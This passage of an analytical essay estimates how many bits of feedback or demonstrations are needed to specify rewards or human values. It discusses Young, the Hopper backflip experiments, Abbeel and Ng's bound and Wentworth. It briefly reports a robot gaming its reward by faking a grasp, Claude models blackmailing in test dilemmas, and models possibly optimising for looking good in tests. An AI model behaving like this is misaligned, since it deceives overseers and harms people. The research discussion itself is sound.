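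OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an account of the same project, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. More labels from the same viewpoint would have rewarded the trick. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that helped people judge depth, which made the labels more informative about grasping without increasing their number.

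Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that a specification must always miss some information about harm. Young claims that a specification's mutual information with the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless is always smaller than the entropy of that classification, H(O). In Young's example, people's labels for 1,000 medical triage scenarios have an entropy of 0.8 bits and a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits, leaving a gap of 0.4 bits.

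This entropy measures disagreement about verdicts, not the length of a rule. An entropy of 0.8 bits means labellers split about 76 to 24, and the entropy of a yes-or-no verdict can't exceed 1 bit. A rule that counts every second patient on a list as harmed has an entropy of 1 bit and a very short program, while a rule that counts one case in a thousand as harm, each time for a different reason, has an entropy of about 0.01 bits and could need a very long program. Young's "semantic entropy" measures uncertainty about which meaning of "harm" someone has in mind. Choosing among three equally common meanings takes 1.58 bits, which doesn't include the bits needed to write out the definitions.

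The proof that a gap must remain is only a sketch, and it assumes that a specification can't contain complete information about something outside itself. A written record of a coin toss is a counterexample, because it contains complete information about the result. Young may still be right that nobody will ever specify harm completely, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

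Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Their system trained several networks to predict which of two clips the person would prefer, then showed the person the pairs for which the predictions differed most. This is a rough way to find questions whose two answers are about equally likely. The researchers call it a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

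OpenAI describes the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback. Ignoring ties, that is the most entropy the answers could have. The answers probably carried less information about the target. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a clear preference produces the right answer only 95% of the time. Each answer then carries at most 0.71 bits, and all 900 carry at most about 640.

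OpenAI also published a reward function for the backflip that its researchers had written by hand. It is about 200 characters long, or 1,600 bits, so 900 comparisons would seem too few to specify it, since each provides at most one bit. But merging its lines and dropping the variable names shortens it to about 70 characters, or 560 bits, which is less than the 900 bits the comparisons could provide.

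Neither length explains why the training worked. The function uses measurements the simulator supplies, such as the robot's height, so its length is an upper bound on a conditional complexity. It also specifies a slightly different target. The researchers spent two hours writing it and found the backflip it produced much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on which reward functions the learner can represent and which it favours. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes training the same robot to do double backflips with 300 comparisons. A double backflip seems harder to specify, because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already rotated. The new reward model could use this history, and a model that considered only the current moment failed. In terms of the formula, the failed model gave acceptable targets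 a prior weight of zero, so no number of labels would have been enough. The single and double backflip experiments also differed in other ways, so the drop from 900 to 300 comparisons doesn't measure the effect of the prior alone.

### Twenty billion demonstrations

The LessWrong post *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about learning from demonstrations. It calculates that a learner would need at least 20 billion demonstrations if human values were complex, and about 1/200 as many if values passed through a narrow bottleneck.

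The calculation uses a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether a car has just crashed or which lane it is in. A learner that sees m demonstrations will, with probability at least 1 − δ, perform within ε of the expert if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

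The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. The learner looks about 10 steps ahead if γ is 0.9 and about 100 if it is 0.99. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The ratio between the two columns is about 177, which the post rounds to 200.

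But Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are sufficient, not that they are necessary. In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a grid with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99. With the post's values for ε and δ, the formula gives about a billion demonstrations, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few. In a driving simulation, the learner imitated five driving styles after one two-minute demonstration of each. One of the styles was to hit as many cars as possible.

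The tolerance is also much stricter than the 10% the post gives for an ε of 0.1, because ε is an absolute amount. With rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted total can reach 100, so 0.1 is only 0.1% of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum would mean setting ε to 10, and the 21 billion demonstrations would fall to 2.1 million.

Even with the right tolerance, k counts only the weights the learner has to estimate and leaves out the definitions of the features, so it is not a description length. A reward with 1,000 simple features and equal weights could have a very short program, while a reward with the single feature "how good this future is" has a k of 1 even though the definition of that feature contains all of V. Abbeel and Ng's learner also only has to perform about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's reward function, and can do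 so without identifying that function.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the minimum number of samples grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states the world can be in. They construct a set of problems whose demonstrations are hard to tell apart, then use Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably anyone can pick the right member of a set from limited information. Their result applies to the set as a whole and doesn't give a number for one particular V.

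### Which data teach values

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of data for teaching a language model to behave well. The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail someone. Training on good responses to such dilemmas reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

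The subject of the data also mattered. Three million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Training on those scenarios improved scores on the test but not on separate audits, so the resemblance may have been a disadvantage.

The larger dataset was 28 times the size of the smaller one, so size was a poor guide to what the models learned. This is possibly because many goals, including looking good in tests, would lead a model to avoid blackmail in a particular story. Giving reasons rules out some of these goals, and advice about other people's problems covers cases that the stories leave out. But Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour rather than information about a target. The advice might instead have increased the influence of a concept the model already had, which would take very few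 bits.

### Bits about values

In the discussion of Wentworth's talk, the reader who objected to his definition of a bit thought that information about human values was plentiful, since you can get some by pointing a camera at almost anything or reading almost anything on the internet. But the reader thought nobody knows how to use it to build an AI whose actions have a chosen effect. Wentworth replied that getting the information and knowing how to use it were the same problem, because information that can't narrow the search isn't information about the thing you are searching for. The reader thought this made "information" mean whatever people know how to do. Discoveries about how to build something usually aren't interchangeable the way bits are, so a large supply of one can't make up for the lack of another.

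Part of this dispute disappears once we specify whose prior we are using. The fruit and cake example showed that the same meals fit opposite values, so a learner with no view about how behaviour relates to values could watch a million hours of footage and become very good at predicting meals without learning anything about V. The footage is plentiful, as the reader said, but it carries information about values only for a learner that assumes some connection between behaviour and values, which is close to Wentworth's point. A short assumption about that connection could help the learner more than any amount of additional footage.

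The reader is still right that a system's beliefs about what people value are different from the goal it pursues, and that evidence can make the beliefs accurate without changing the goal. In the argument about training, P(A) must therefore be the weight the training process gives to acceptable goals, not the weight the system gives to correct beliefs about V. Nobody has measured P(A) for human values, so we don't yet know whether 50 bits, 8,000 or some other number would be enough.
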